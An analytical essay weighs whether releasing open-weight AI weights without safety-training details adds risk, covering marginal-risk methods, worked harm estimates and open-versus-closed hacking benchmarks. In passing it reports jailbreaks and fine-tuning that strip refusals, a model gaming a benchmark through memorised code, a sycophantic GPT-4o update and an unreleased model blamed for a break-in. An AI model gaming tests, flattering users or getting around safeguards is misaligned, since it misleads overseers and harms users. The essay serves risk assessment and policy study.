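# Does releasing an open-weight AI model without its safety training details make the world more dangerous than not releasing it?

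## Open weights, safety training and what developers can leave out

An open-weight AI model is a model whose weights anyone can download. The weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, billions or even trillions of them, and with a modest amount of code they are all a computer needs to run it. Several large developers publish them. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, put the weights of its Kimi K3.1 Pro on the model-sharing site Hugging Face in November 2026, as TechNode reported in *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). Amazon followed in December with Ergo, and DeepSeek, another Chinese company, offers V4.1-Flash. The strongest models on the market remain closed, which means that their developers keep the weights to themselves. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led in early December, with Kimi K3.1 Pro about three months behind the closed models by the count of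 Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*

Some developers publish a model's weights with a long account of how they made it safe and how it performed in tests. Others include only a few sentences or nothing usable, which makes the release undocumented. An undocumented release combines two acts, publishing the weights and withholding the safety details, and one may matter far more than the other.

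### What a download gives

Some open-weight models are small enough to run on a single computer. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes two such models, released in August 2025. The larger has about 117 billion weights in a 61-gigabyte file and fits on a single 80-gigabyte graphics processor. The smaller runs on a machine with 16 gigabytes of memory, which many laptops have. Other models are much larger. The weights of Kimi K3, the model from which Moonshot built K3.1 Pro, take up 1.4 terabytes, according to the news site Forkast. Holding them in memory would take eighteen of those processors, so most people who want to run the model will rent the hardware.

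Anyone who has the file can run the model in private, look inside it, pass it on and change it. People usually change a model by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on examples they choose. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) mentions people who adapt models to minority languages, legal drafting and medical notes. Fine-tuning works just as well for harmful purposes. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) count thousands of open-weight text models fine-tuned specifically to disable their safeguards.

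Releasing a model's weights does not make it open source in the full sense, since developers usually keep the training data and code private. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) covers sixteen notable open releases and finds that none includes the data recipe that the standard definition of open-source AI requires. So it is normal for developers to leave things out, and missing safety details are one omission among several.

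People use a hosted model by sending requests to a service, and the weights never leave the provider's servers. The developer can therefore check who its customers are, watch for misuse, ban accounts, and patch or withdraw the model. Casper and colleagues give an example from April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind much of ChatGPT. Outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the previous version. OpenAI cannot do the same with its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than three million times a month.

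Open-weight and hosted models overlap. Some developers let customers fine-tune a hosted model without access to its weights, though the developer can still see the altered copy and shut it down. Many open-weight models are also available as hosted ones. Moonshot offered K3.1 Pro through its own apps for almost two weeks before it published the weights. It can still ban someone who misuses those apps, but it has no control over someone who runs a private copy.

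### Safety training, step by step

A large language model gets most of its knowledge from pretraining, the first phase of training, in which it learns from an enormous body of text. Safety work can start before this phase with data filtering, in which the developer removes dangerous material so that the model never learns it. For gpt-oss, OpenAI reused filters it had built for GPT-4o to remove harmful content, especially hazardous knowledge about biology. Filtering this much text well is hard. Filters miss some dangerous documents and discard some harmless ones, and the developer may discover a mistake only after a long and expensive training run.

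Developers can also filter the new data introduced in later phases of training. Moonshot found that Kimi's ability to break into software was rising during training, although nobody had set out to teach it hacking. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), a close reading of the company's launch post, reports that Moonshot traced the ability to security material in the general training data and security exercises among the model's practice tasks. Moonshot removed both before the open release. This filtering lowered the model's score on Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws, where a version without the cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks and the released version solved 81%. The released model is still much better at hacking than the older K3, which solved 33.3%, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026).

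After pretraining, developers train a model to refuse harmful requests. They give it examples of such requests and reward it for declining, until it also declines similar requests it has not seen before. This changes what the model does with its knowledge but doesn't remove the knowledge. A model that refuses to explain how to grow a pathogen may still have the answer in its weights, and fine-tuning can bring it out again. Fine-tuning can bring out much less if the model was never trained on the relevant papers. This difference hardly shows in a chat window, but it matters a great deal once the weights are public, because outsiders can then fine-tune the model.

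OpenAI also trained gpt-oss to rank its instructions. If a business sets a rule that the model must never reveal a password, the model should not give it to a customer, however the customer words the request.

The developer then tests the model. In the simplest tests, the developer gives the model a fixed set of harmful requests and a second model grades the answers. Other tests wrap the requests in jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around refusals. In red-teaming, people attack the model in any way they can think of, looking for failures that a fixed list would miss. Testing makes a model safer only if the developer acts on the results, by training the model further or holding it back.

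An attacker can retrain an open-weight model, so developers also need to test how dangerous it could become after retraining. In a worst-case fine-tuning test, the developer retrains the model as an attacker would. OpenAI rewarded gpt-oss-120b for complying with unsafe requests, which removed its refusals. It then trained one copy on biological data from human experts and on web browsing, and another on hacking challenges. Neither copy reached what OpenAI classes as "High" capability, and the company went ahead with the release.

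### Safeguards that stay with the service

The provider of a hosted model usually runs filters that screen what users ask and what the model answers, and has people or programs look for suspicious patterns across many conversations. These safeguards are separate from the model, so someone who downloads the weights does not get them. OpenAI called its gpt-oss document a "model card" rather than a "system card" because other companies would build the systems around the model, and some would have to add protections to match those in OpenAI's own products.

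Some developers, including Alibaba, IBM and NVIDIA, have released companion models that filter harmful content alongside their open weights. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* describes such filters as useful against accidents and unsophisticated misuse, and as a component for businesses that want a safe product. But anyone can choose not to run the filter, so the only technical protection in a release against a determined attacker is what training has put into the weights or kept out of them.

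### What a safety account can contain

The gpt-oss model card is one of the more detailed accounts of safety training that an open-weight developer has published, and it gives a good idea of what is missing from less detailed ones.

| Part of the account | What OpenAI reported for gpt-oss-120b | What outsiders lack without it |
|---|---|---|
| Data filtered | Filters against hazardous biological knowledge, reused from GPT-4o | Whether the model is ignorant of a subject or merely declines to discuss it |
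| Training methods | Training to refuse, to resist jailbreaks and to rank instructions | Which protections to expect, and how someone might remove them |
| Test results | Safe answers in 69% to 97% of conversations, depending on the type of harm, on the harder of two test sets | Where the model fails, and how often |
| Known failures | 78% success at resisting one type of planted instruction, against 92% for the hosted o4-mini | Which weak points need extra protection |
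| Worst-case test | Below "High" capability in biology and hacking after hostile retraining | How capable a misuser could make the model |
| Outside review | 22 recommendations, of which OpenAI acted on 11 | Whether anyone independent examined the methods |

Much of this is useful to people with no interest in misuse. The model writes out its reasoning before it answers, and OpenAI deliberately put no training pressure on that text so that others could monitor it for signs of misbehaviour. As a result, the text can contain material that breaks OpenAI's own safety policies, and the company warns developers not to show it to users unfiltered. A firm building a homework helper would want to know that before releasing it to pupils.

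Even detailed accounts of safety work leave things out. OpenAI's description of its filtering does not state how much text was removed. Casper and colleagues complain that model cards often lack this figure, which makes it hard to work out why filtering works in some models but not others. They also found that some of the longer passages on safe data in developers' reports were about later fine-tuning, with little on pretraining data.

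Moonshot's account of K3.1 Pro is moderately detailed. The company disclosed the stages at which it removed data and how much capability the model lost as a result, a with-and-without comparison that Maier calls rare. But the test was internal and outsiders cannot check it, and Maier found no information on the training data or the computing power behind the model. A less detailed account would also leave out the comparison, and might simply say that the developer takes safety seriously.

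### Three histories behind the same file

Nobody can tell from a model's weights alone how it was trained. When a developer releases a model without describing any safety work, it may have done the work but left it undocumented, either to protect a trade secret or because nobody had time to write it up. It may also have done no safety work at all. Outsiders can't tell which is true from the missing documentation.

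Casper and colleagues checked the technical reports of widely used open-weight models for five types of safeguard, including safety-minded data filtering and tests under hostile retraining. The report on DeepSeek-R1 mentions none of them. Casper and colleagues warn that "no mention" does not mean that a developer did nothing. They offer three possible reasons why reports generally omit these safeguards: developers do not use them, use them without reporting it, or lack methods that work well enough to be worth using. Training that makes a model resist tampering, for example, is still weak, so developers may have no usable method to document. The survey also left out ordinary refusal training, so a model with "no mention" in every column might still refuse many harmful requests.

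The danger of a release depends partly on whether the developer did safety work without describing it or skipped the work. If OpenAI had published gpt-oss without its card, the weights would have been identical, and an attacker would have faced the same refusals and the same gaps in the model's knowledge. The omission would have hurt everyone who relies on the card to build, test or defend. If a developer skipped the work, the weights lack those protections, and an honest account would reveal the problem without fixing it. Outsiders can test a downloaded model to narrow down which case applies, but only after the release.

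### No way back

An open-weight release is permanent once people have downloaded the model. Hugging Face or GitHub can take a model down, and Bengio and colleagues think this deters many casual misusers, but a motivated person will find a copy that someone has saved or posted elsewhere. The developer can publish a corrected version but cannot make people switch to it. The UK AI Security Institute still sees some value in both steps, since halting downloads slows the spread and a better replacement makes the old model obsolete sooner.

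This is the main argument for a staged release, in which a developer opens a model in steps, for example to vetted testers first and to everyone later. The developer can stop at any step before publishing the weights. Leaving out the safety training details is easier to reverse, because the developer can publish them after the weights, although that will be too late for anyone who has already built on the model without them.

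## How to compare a release with no release

A developer with a finished model can release the weights with a usable account of the safety training, release them without one, or keep them private. Comparing these choices requires estimating the expected harm of each, which is the sum of the damage in every possible outcome multiplied by that outcome's probability. For example, a one-in-a-thousand chance of an attack that does 1,000 units of damage adds one unit of expected harm. An undocumented release makes the world more dangerous than no release if its expected harm is higher.

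The net harm of a release is the harm it causes minus the harm it prevents. A release prevents harm if, for example, defenders use the model to fix software flaws that criminals would otherwise have exploited. Cheaper software and faster research are also benefits, but they are left out because they don't make the world less dangerous in this sense. A government deciding whether to allow a release would weigh them separately.

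### The weights effect and the details effect

The difference between an undocumented release and no release is the sum of two effects:

- **Weights effect** = expected harm of a documented release − expected harm of no release
- **Details effect** = expected harm of an undocumented release − expected harm of a documented release

The documented release has a plus sign in one line and a minus sign in the other, so it cancels out when you add them. The sum is correct whatever the numbers are, even if either effect is negative.

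Separating the two effects is useful because they have different remedies. Publishing the missing safety training details later can still reduce the details effect, but it does nothing about the weights effect. If someone objects to an undocumented release because criminals can fine-tune away the refusals, they are objecting to the publication of the weights, and a perfect model card would not help. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (Basdevant, François and colleagues, 2024) similarly treats weights and documentation as different parts of an AI system, each of which a developer can open to a greater or lesser degree.

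The details effect is the difference in danger between releasing the same weights with and without the safety training details. This comparison is useful to a developer whose model is already trained. It is less useful to a government considering whether to require a safety account with every release, because developers who expect outsiders to read the account may do more safety work. Such a rule could therefore change the weights too, and its benefit could be larger than the details effect of any single release.

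### Six steps for estimating added risk

The expected harm a release adds, compared with no release, is usually called its marginal risk. The situation without the release is the baseline. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) sets out six steps for estimating the marginal risk of open-weight models, adapted from the way computer security experts analyse threats. Spear-phishing, in which a criminal tailors an email to trick one particular person, shows how the steps work.

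1. **Threat identification.** The analyst names the misuse, the people who would attempt it and the resources they have. Here, a small criminal group uses an open-weight model to write thousands of personal emails.
2. **Existing risk.** Criminals already write such emails by hand or with hosted models, and some of them succeed.
3. **Existing defences.** Email providers and operating systems filter out many of these messages, whoever or whatever wrote them.
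4. **Evidence of marginal risk.** It isn't enough to show that the model writes a convincing email. The evidence has to show that more victims lose money than would have done without the model.
5. **Ease of defending against the new risk.** Providers may be able to improve their filters, perhaps with the same model.
6. **Uncertainty and assumptions.** The analyst states what the estimate depends on, such as how quickly models will improve or become cheaper to run.

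A hosted model may also offer less protection against spear-phishing than people expect. The text of a phishing email often looks like ordinary marketing, and the harmful part is the link or attachment, which is never given to the model. A provider can still look for one account that writes thousands of such emails, which nobody can do for a private copy of an open-weight model. The marginal risk of release depends on how often that monitoring works.

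Kapoor and colleagues applied the six steps to seven earlier studies of misuse, on subjects from phishing to bioweapons, and found six of the analyses incomplete. They conclude that the studies were not enough on their own to show that open-weight models added risk, though they stress that this does not make the studies wrong. One study, for instance, found that language models could give accurate information about pathogens that could cause a pandemic, but the same information was already on the internet.

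"Marginal" means additional here, though some readers took it to mean small and the authors had to explain that they were describing a comparison. They worked through two cases. They judged the marginal risk to be considerable for sexual images of real people made without consent. Anyone could fine-tune an open image model to depict a particular person, and many such models ran on an ordinary laptop or phone. They judged the marginal risk to be low for automated discovery of software flaws. That judgement dates from February 2024, when they knew of no evidence that criminals had used open-weight models for this purpose, and it is weak evidence about the risk from a model as good at hacking as Kimi K3.1 Pro.

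The comparison has since become standard advice. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, recommend that developers compare an open-weight model with existing tools and closed models before releasing it. They note that most evaluations still lack such a systematic comparison. Their framework comes from the safety organisation Concordia AI and Z.AI, the Chinese company that makes the GLM models.

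Even a complete six-step analysis is not enough to decide whether to release a model. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their steps leave out the benefits of a release and the downsides of not releasing, and can't cover dangers nobody has thought of.

### Choosing the baseline

Two analysts who agree on everything about a model can still report very different marginal risks if they compare it with different baselines. Alaga and Chen (2025), in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, distinguish a baseline without modern AI, such as the technology of 2023, from one that includes the riskiest models already available. They found that developers did not consistently specify which baseline they used.

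Some of the most careful numerical work uses the baseline without AI. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) describes separate models for different attackers and crimes, including ransomware attacks on small businesses. The researchers first estimate the risk assuming AI gives attackers no significant help, then assuming every attacker makes full use of it. The companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), explains that the starting estimates come largely from historical rates, past incidents and expert review. This method is a good way to estimate how much AI adds to cybercrime in total, but it doesn't measure how much one more model would add.

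The danger from a particular release has to be compared with the danger in the world as it would be without that release, including all the other models people could use. A known weakness of this baseline is that a long series of releases can add a lot of danger even if each one adds only a little.

Marginal risk is also easy to misjudge. In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) reviewed the safety policies of thirteen AI organisations and found that at least six referred, openly or by implication, to risk relative to competitors' models. To make this comparison, a company must know how capable the other model is and how well its developer has protected it, and companies often lack that information. Even if an equally capable model already exists, releasing another still adds some risk. Harm from bad mental health advice, for example, probably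 rises with the number of people using risky models, and an attacker may be able to do more with two slightly different models than with either alone.

If the other model is hosted, its provider can withdraw or restrict it, as *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out, whereas open weights remain available. A developer whose baseline assumes that today's hosted models will always be available will underestimate the risk its own release adds.

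Marginal risk should also be expressed as an absolute amount. Koessler and colleagues (2024) observe in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* that a 5% rise matters far more for heart attacks, which kill many people, than for shark attacks, which kill very few. Suppose one model raises a group's chance of a successful attack from 1% to 1.5%, and another raises it from 40% to 40.5%. The relative increases are 50% and about 1%, but both models add half a percentage point, so they add the same expected harm if the attacks do equal damage.

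### What "no release" can mean

The effect of a release depends on what would have happened without it. The model might have stayed closed, but Bengio and colleagues list four arrangements that people commonly call closed, ranging from a model that no outsider can use to one that customers can fine-tune through a service. The developer might also have published the weights later, or somebody else might have published an equally capable model first.

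**The developer keeps the model internal.** Attackers and defenders outside the company get nothing from it unless somebody steals the weights. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed theft as of December 2025. An internal model can still do damage. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) describes a July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI's investigation concluded that one of its own unreleased research models, running with reduced safeguards, was mainly responsible.

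**The developer offers the model only as a hosted service.** Some attackers will get past the service's safeguards, so Kapoor and colleagues warn analysts not to assume that a hosted model is safe. Customers who can fine-tune the model may also be able to weaken its refusals. But defenders can use the service too, and may already be getting much of the benefit that open weights would bring. Publishing the weights adds only what attackers and defenders could not already do through the service. In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, Seger and colleagues (2023) urge developers to consider whether they could provide the benefits of openness by other means, such as hosted access.

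**The developer publishes the weights later.** OpenAI announced the largest version of GPT-2 in 2019 and published it 264 days later, by Commey's count. Moonshot published Kimi K3 after eleven days. Z.AI let vetted security partners test GLM-5.3 first, then widened access, and published the weights last. Tse and colleagues use the GLM-5.3 case to argue that developers should often ask how to release a model, not just whether to.

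A delay postpones harm, and it can also prevent some of it if defenders use the time well. Commey gives a formula for the chance that a selected group of defenders will have protection in place before attackers find a substitute and before the weights become public. Suppose defenders finish at an average rate of μ per year, attackers find a substitute at an average rate of λ per year, and the delay lasts τ years. The chance is then

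μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

If defenders need two years on average (μ = 0.5) and attackers need three months (λ = 4), a one-year delay succeeds only 11% of the time, and extending it indefinitely would barely raise that figure. If defenders need about five months (μ = 2.5) and attackers about a year (λ = 0.95), the same delay succeeds about 70% of the time. These rates are illustrations, since nobody has measured the real ones, but they show why the length of a delay is a poor guide to how much protection it gives.

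**Another developer soon publishes an equal model.** Withholding the weights then only delays access to a model this capable. Commey calculates how much a release adds to someone's abilities after t years by multiplying the model's usefulness by the chance that the person would still have no substitute. That chance is e^(−λt), where λ is the yearly rate of finding substitutes. For a model equally useful to both sides, the release adds 3.7 times as much to attackers' abilities as to defenders' after one year if defenders take eight months on average to find a substitute and attackers take five years. It adds more to defenders' abilities if attackers find substitutes faster than defenders do.

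Withholding the weights does not weaken an attacker that already has an equal model, perhaps a government that has built its own, and it may deprive defenders of a useful tool. But it may still stop less capable criminals who have no substitute, so an analyst needs to compare release with no release separately for each kind of attacker.

### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that 200 capable groups attempt a certain kind of attack each year. An undocumented release gives each group a chance of success 0.5 percentage points higher than its best alternative would. This increase is the model's uplift. Each successful attack causes a loss of 100 units. The attackers' extra harm is

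200 × 0.005 × 100 = 100 units a year

Defenders also use the model to prevent 60 units of harm a year that they could not have prevented without it. The weights effect is therefore 100 − 60 = 40 units a year. The missing safety details cause another 10 units a year, for instance because businesses build products without knowing the model's weak points. The total is 50 units a year, and the details effect is a fifth of that.

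This result assumes that the developer would otherwise keep the model internal and that no equal model appears. If another developer would publish an equal open-weight model five months later, the release adds 50 × 5/12, or about 21 units in total. Five months is within the UK AI Security Institute's July 2026 estimate that leading open-weight models lag by four to seven months in hacking.

Now suppose the alternative is a hosted service. Attackers still get 0.1 points of uplift despite the monitoring, and that uplift causes 20 units of harm a year. Defenders use the service to avert 45 of the 60 units, so it makes the world safer by 25 units a year compared with keeping the model internal. The undocumented release makes the world more dangerous by 50 units on the same comparison, so it is 75 units a year more dangerous than the hosted service.

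| What would happen without the release | Harm the undocumented release adds |
|---|---|
| The model stays internal and no equal appears | 50 units a year |
| The developer offers a hosted service | 75 units a year |
| The developer waits a year, with nobody using the model meanwhile | 50 units in total |
| Another developer publishes an equal model after five months | About 21 units in total |

If a model is already available as a hosted service, releasing its weights adds less to both the harm attackers can do and the good defenders can do, so the service can make the release look better or worse. Here it makes the release look worse, because the service already provides most of the defensive benefit.

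### Which inputs change the answer

In the example, the release stops being harmful on balance if the uplift falls from 0.5 to 0.25 percentage points. Attackers then cause 50 extra units of harm, the missing details add 10 and defenders avert 60, which leaves zero. Halving the number of groups or the loss per attack instead has the same result, as long as defenders still avert 60 units. Raising the harm that defenders avert from 60 to 110 also leaves zero. A change in any of these inputs can therefore change whether the release makes the world more or less dangerous.

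The details effect can change whether a release makes the world safer or more dangerous only when the other effects nearly cancel out. The weights effect is zero at an uplift of 0.3 points. Between 0.25 and 0.3 points, releasing the weights with the details would make the world slightly safer, while releasing them without the details would make it slightly more dangerous. Outside that range, the missing details change only the size of the overall effect.

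The time until an equal model appears also affects only the size of the net harm or benefit, provided that attackers and defenders both benefit at a steady rate from the first day. In practice, one side may be quicker. If attackers can use the model immediately but defenders need three months to put it to work, defenders avert only 10 units of harm in the first five months instead of 25. The release then adds about 36 units of harm over that period instead of 21. With an uplift of 0.25 points, it adds 15 units instead of zero.

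Commey compared four policies by running a larger model of the same kind with 2,048 combinations of thirteen inputs. Publishing open weights with their default safeguards was best in 44% of the combinations. Giving selected defenders early access before publishing was best in 31%, hosted or otherwise controlled access in 18%, and publishing with minimal restrictions in 7%. Commey chose the input ranges to illustrate how the policies compare, so these shares are not probabilities. Controlled access was best in 32% of cases with wider ranges and in 8% with narrower ones.

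How the result changes with the inputs is more informative. Controlled access was the better option in 2.5% of the combinations where misuse by unskilled, opportunistic attackers was lowest, and in 38% where it was highest. How quickly sophisticated attackers found substitutes mattered less, although arguments about withholding models often focus on it. Commey's model also counts benefits such as privacy and competition, so its results don't measure danger alone. It has no term for missing safety documentation, so it can help estimate the effect of releasing the weights but not the effect of withholding the safety training details.

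Nobody has good measurements of the most important inputs to this comparison. Commey lists several that are missing, including how long sophisticated attackers need to find a substitute, how many attackers could act only with a public release, and how long defenders take to turn access into working protection. Uplift is especially hard to measure when success is rare. If groups succeed 1% of the time with their best alternative, a controlled trial would need about 28,000 attempts with the model and as many without it to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 1.25%. Analysts therefore have to rely on less direct evidence, beginning with what attackers can already get elsewhere.

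## What attackers can already get elsewhere

What an attacker gains from a model depends on how capable it is, whether anyone can watch or stop its use, what it costs, and how much skill and preparation it takes. People who favour an open-weight release often argue that attackers can already get the same thing elsewhere, which can be true in some of these respects and false in others. For example, a new model may be no more capable than existing ones but still give many people their first chance to use those capabilities unobserved.

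### Ability, oversight, price and effort

An AI ability can exist without being available to most attackers, as happened with Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic announced it in April 2026 as the first AI model that could build sophisticated exploits on its own from start to finish. An exploit is code that uses a flaw in a program to make it do something its owner never intended, such as handing over files. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), who work at Anthropic, report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that the company limited the model to trusted defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. An ordinary criminal gang had no way to use it. An open-weight model of equal ability would have greatly expanded what such a gang could do, even without advancing the state of the art.

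Most hosted models fall between Mythos Preview and a free download, since anyone can sign up but the provider's safeguards still apply. This complicates comparing their test scores with those of open-weight models. When the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government testing body, measures how well closed models can hack, it has the provider's filters switched off to see everything the model can do, but the public versions have the filters on. Attackers are therefore likely to get less out of a closed model than it showed in testing, and they may get more out of an open-weight model because they can remove its refusals and train it further.

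Price matters most to attackers who work in bulk, such as a gang that probes thousands of small companies. A spy agency with one target may hardly notice it. Effort is harder to measure. An attacker has to rent the hardware or find a provider, connect the model to tools that let it run commands, and recognise which results are worth pursuing. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that attackers' skill in using AI lags behind their desire to use it. A release that is easier to use could therefore add risk even if it is no more capable than earlier models.

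### A gap of four to seven months

The capability gap is the time between a closed model reaching an ability and an open-weight model matching it. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published its first public measurement of the gap in hacking, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* AISI tested Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, each a contender for the leading open-weight model when it was released. It gave them the same tasks as a series of closed models, looked for the closed model that performed about as well as each, and measured the gap as the time between the two models' release dates.

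One part of the study used 70 narrow tasks, each testing a specific skill such as finding a vulnerability, attacking a website or working out what a program does without its source code. Eighteen suit someone with a technical background but little security experience, eight call for ten or more years in the field, and the other 44 lie in between. Each model had five attempts at every task, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) per attempt. GLM-5.2, from June 2026, performed about as well at all four difficulty levels as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, which were both about four months older. V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

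The other part tested whether a model could carry out a long attack without help. In a simulation called "The Last Ones", the model starts with a foothold in a corporate network of about 20 machines and must complete 32 steps in sequence, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was also seven months older and was not among the best closed models at hacking even when it was new.

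Together, these results give a gap of four to seven months. AISI's internal tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025 had found a gap of six to ten months. The gap is probably shrinking, but the evidence for the seven-month figure is weaker. AISI has far fewer simulated networks than narrow tasks, and when a model stalls at step 11, the testers can't tell whether it lacked the hacking skill for that step or lost track of a long task. An attacker may find the second problem easier to fix, by improving the software around the model or stepping in personally. AISI also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models, so it probably underestimated them slightly.

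CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reached a similar result in the same month with different tests. It found GLM-5.2 about as good at hacking as Opus 4.6, again a gap of four months. In overall ability, including mathematics, science and software engineering, it placed the model level with GPT-5.2 from December 2025, a gap of six months. A single figure for how far open-weight models lag can therefore overstate or understate the gap, depending on the kind of misuse.

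GLM-5.2 would also help with much of this work. It refused most of CAISI's 30 openly malicious requests, but it never refused on ten tasks that had it develop an exploit step by step and stated no malicious intent. V4-Pro occasionally declined one of AISI's tasks, and the testers got around this by asking again a few times.

### Kimi K3: better, but still far behind

Moonshot's Kimi K3 came out a month after GLM-5.2. UK AISI and CAISI tested it together before the weights were public, and their assessment places it clearly above GLM-5.2 and well below the best closed models. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives more exact scores.

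| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24.4% | 32.2% | 76.2% |
| Full code execution, out of 41 tasks | 0 | 0 | 20 on average |
| Average step reached in "The Last Ones", out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built ExploitBench from 41 real flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. For each flaw, the model receives a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixed it, and tries to build the most powerful exploit it can. The score is the share of 16 milestones that the model reaches across all 41 flaws, from crashing the program to arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the victim's machine. Kimi K3 could therefore score 32% without ever reaching the last milestone. An attacker who needs a working exploit gets little from the first few milestones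 unless someone with more skill can complete it.

K3's eight-point lead over GLM-5.2 is not large either. CAISI had measured GLM-5.2 at 21.4% a few weeks earlier, three points lower than in the joint test, so the set-up alone can shift a score by a few points. The simulated network is better evidence that K3 was an advance, because K3 got six steps further there on average.

K3 also completed the whole network attack in one of its ten runs, which suggests that it can attack a small, badly defended company network on its own once someone has given it access. Ten runs are too few to estimate its success rate precisely, and the true rate could plausibly be anything from under 1% to about 45%. If it is one in ten, someone who tries ten times has a 65% chance of at least one success. But the simulation has no defenders, and nothing happens when the model sets off an alarm. In a real network, defenders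 might shut the attacker out after the first failed attempt. Four publicly released closed models had also completed the attack before K3, the best two in six and seven runs out of ten.

Those closed models ran without their providers' filters, so an attacker using the public versions would probably have got less from them. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of the attacks. In July 2026, K3 was clearly less capable than the best closed models, but it may have been the most capable hacking model that some attackers could use freely.

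The Decoder suggests a reason why K3 is weak at hacking relative to its strong general scores. Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, has accused Moonshot of distillation, which means training a model on a better model's answers, in this case those of Anthropic's Fable. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so those answers would teach K3 little about hacking. If this conjecture is right, safeguards on closed models also slow hacking progress in the open-weight models that copy them, but a developer can still teach a model to hack in other ways.

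### GLM-5.3 and the commercial interests around it

Z.ai did so within weeks. It built GLM-5.3 on the same base model as GLM-5.2. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that Z.ai attributed all the improvement to further training on practice tasks. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reports that these tasks included exercises in finding vulnerabilities. Z.ai released the weights in August, after a two-week delay for safety work.

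In Z.ai's own tests, its GLM-5.3 model was about level with Anthropic's Mythos 5, a leading closed model, at finding known flaws but well behind at exploiting them. GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, which measures how well a model finds flaws, against 83.8% for Mythos 5. On ExploitBench, which measures how well it exploits them, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% against 78.0%. Attackers need to do both, whereas defenders mostly need to find flaws.

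The CyberGym result calls for some caution. The security company Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on flaws deliberately planted in open-source code and reviewed how the model found them. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that memorised code played a part in about 80% of the successful runs examined. A model that has memorised the original code can spot what has changed, but this doesn't help it find flaws in unfamiliar programs. Irregular has observed the same behaviour in closed models, so memorisation probably distorts the absolute scores more than how the models rank.

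Irregular also tested GLM-5.3 on 13 simulated multi-stage attacks based on real incidents. The model refused none of them and completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. Closed models had begun to make similar progress with GPT-5.2 in December 2025.

In Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 produced 50 full exploits in 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had thought too dangerous to release widely. The difference between these success rates, about 12% and 14%, could easily be chance. Fasano and colleagues also got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time with simple techniques that failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. They conclude that releasing GLM-5.3 significantly increased the abilities available to malicious hackers, and acknowledge that defenders can benefit too.

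Anthropic has a commercial interest in this conclusion because it sells hosted models that compete with free open-weight ones, and it would gain if governments or customers came to see those rivals as unsafe. Z.ai wants to advertise a capable product. Both companies therefore have a reason to present GLM-5.3 as powerful, which makes their agreement weaker evidence than it seems.

Evaluators with less at stake have also assessed GLM-5.3. In an assessment published on 17 September, CAISI also ranked it as the most capable open-weight model at hacking, as Fasano and colleagues note. Japan's AI Safety Institute found it more than twice as capable as its predecessor at developing exploits, according to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). That is consistent with Z.ai's own ExploitBench scores, which rose from 24.4% for the predecessor to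 54.4% for GLM-5.3. CAISI measured Mythos Preview at 57.2% on the same benchmark in July, so a near-tie with GLM-5.3 is believable, even though the two scores come from different set-ups.

Anthropic's comparison of safeguards deserves more scepticism because the company was judging its own product against a competitor's. Outside tests by Irregular support the part about GLM-5.3, which refused nothing in those tests. Weak refusals save only a little work for attackers who can fine-tune a model, since they would remove the refusals anyway. But attackers who can't fine-tune may get help from a model only if simple tricks get past its refusals.

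### What the attack costs

Open-weight models were also cheaper to use than the closed models they matched. At the developers' advertised prices, one full run of AISI's network attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could run V4-Pro about 70 times for the price of one Opus run, but V4-Pro didn't get as far, and the lower price wouldn't help if every run stalled.

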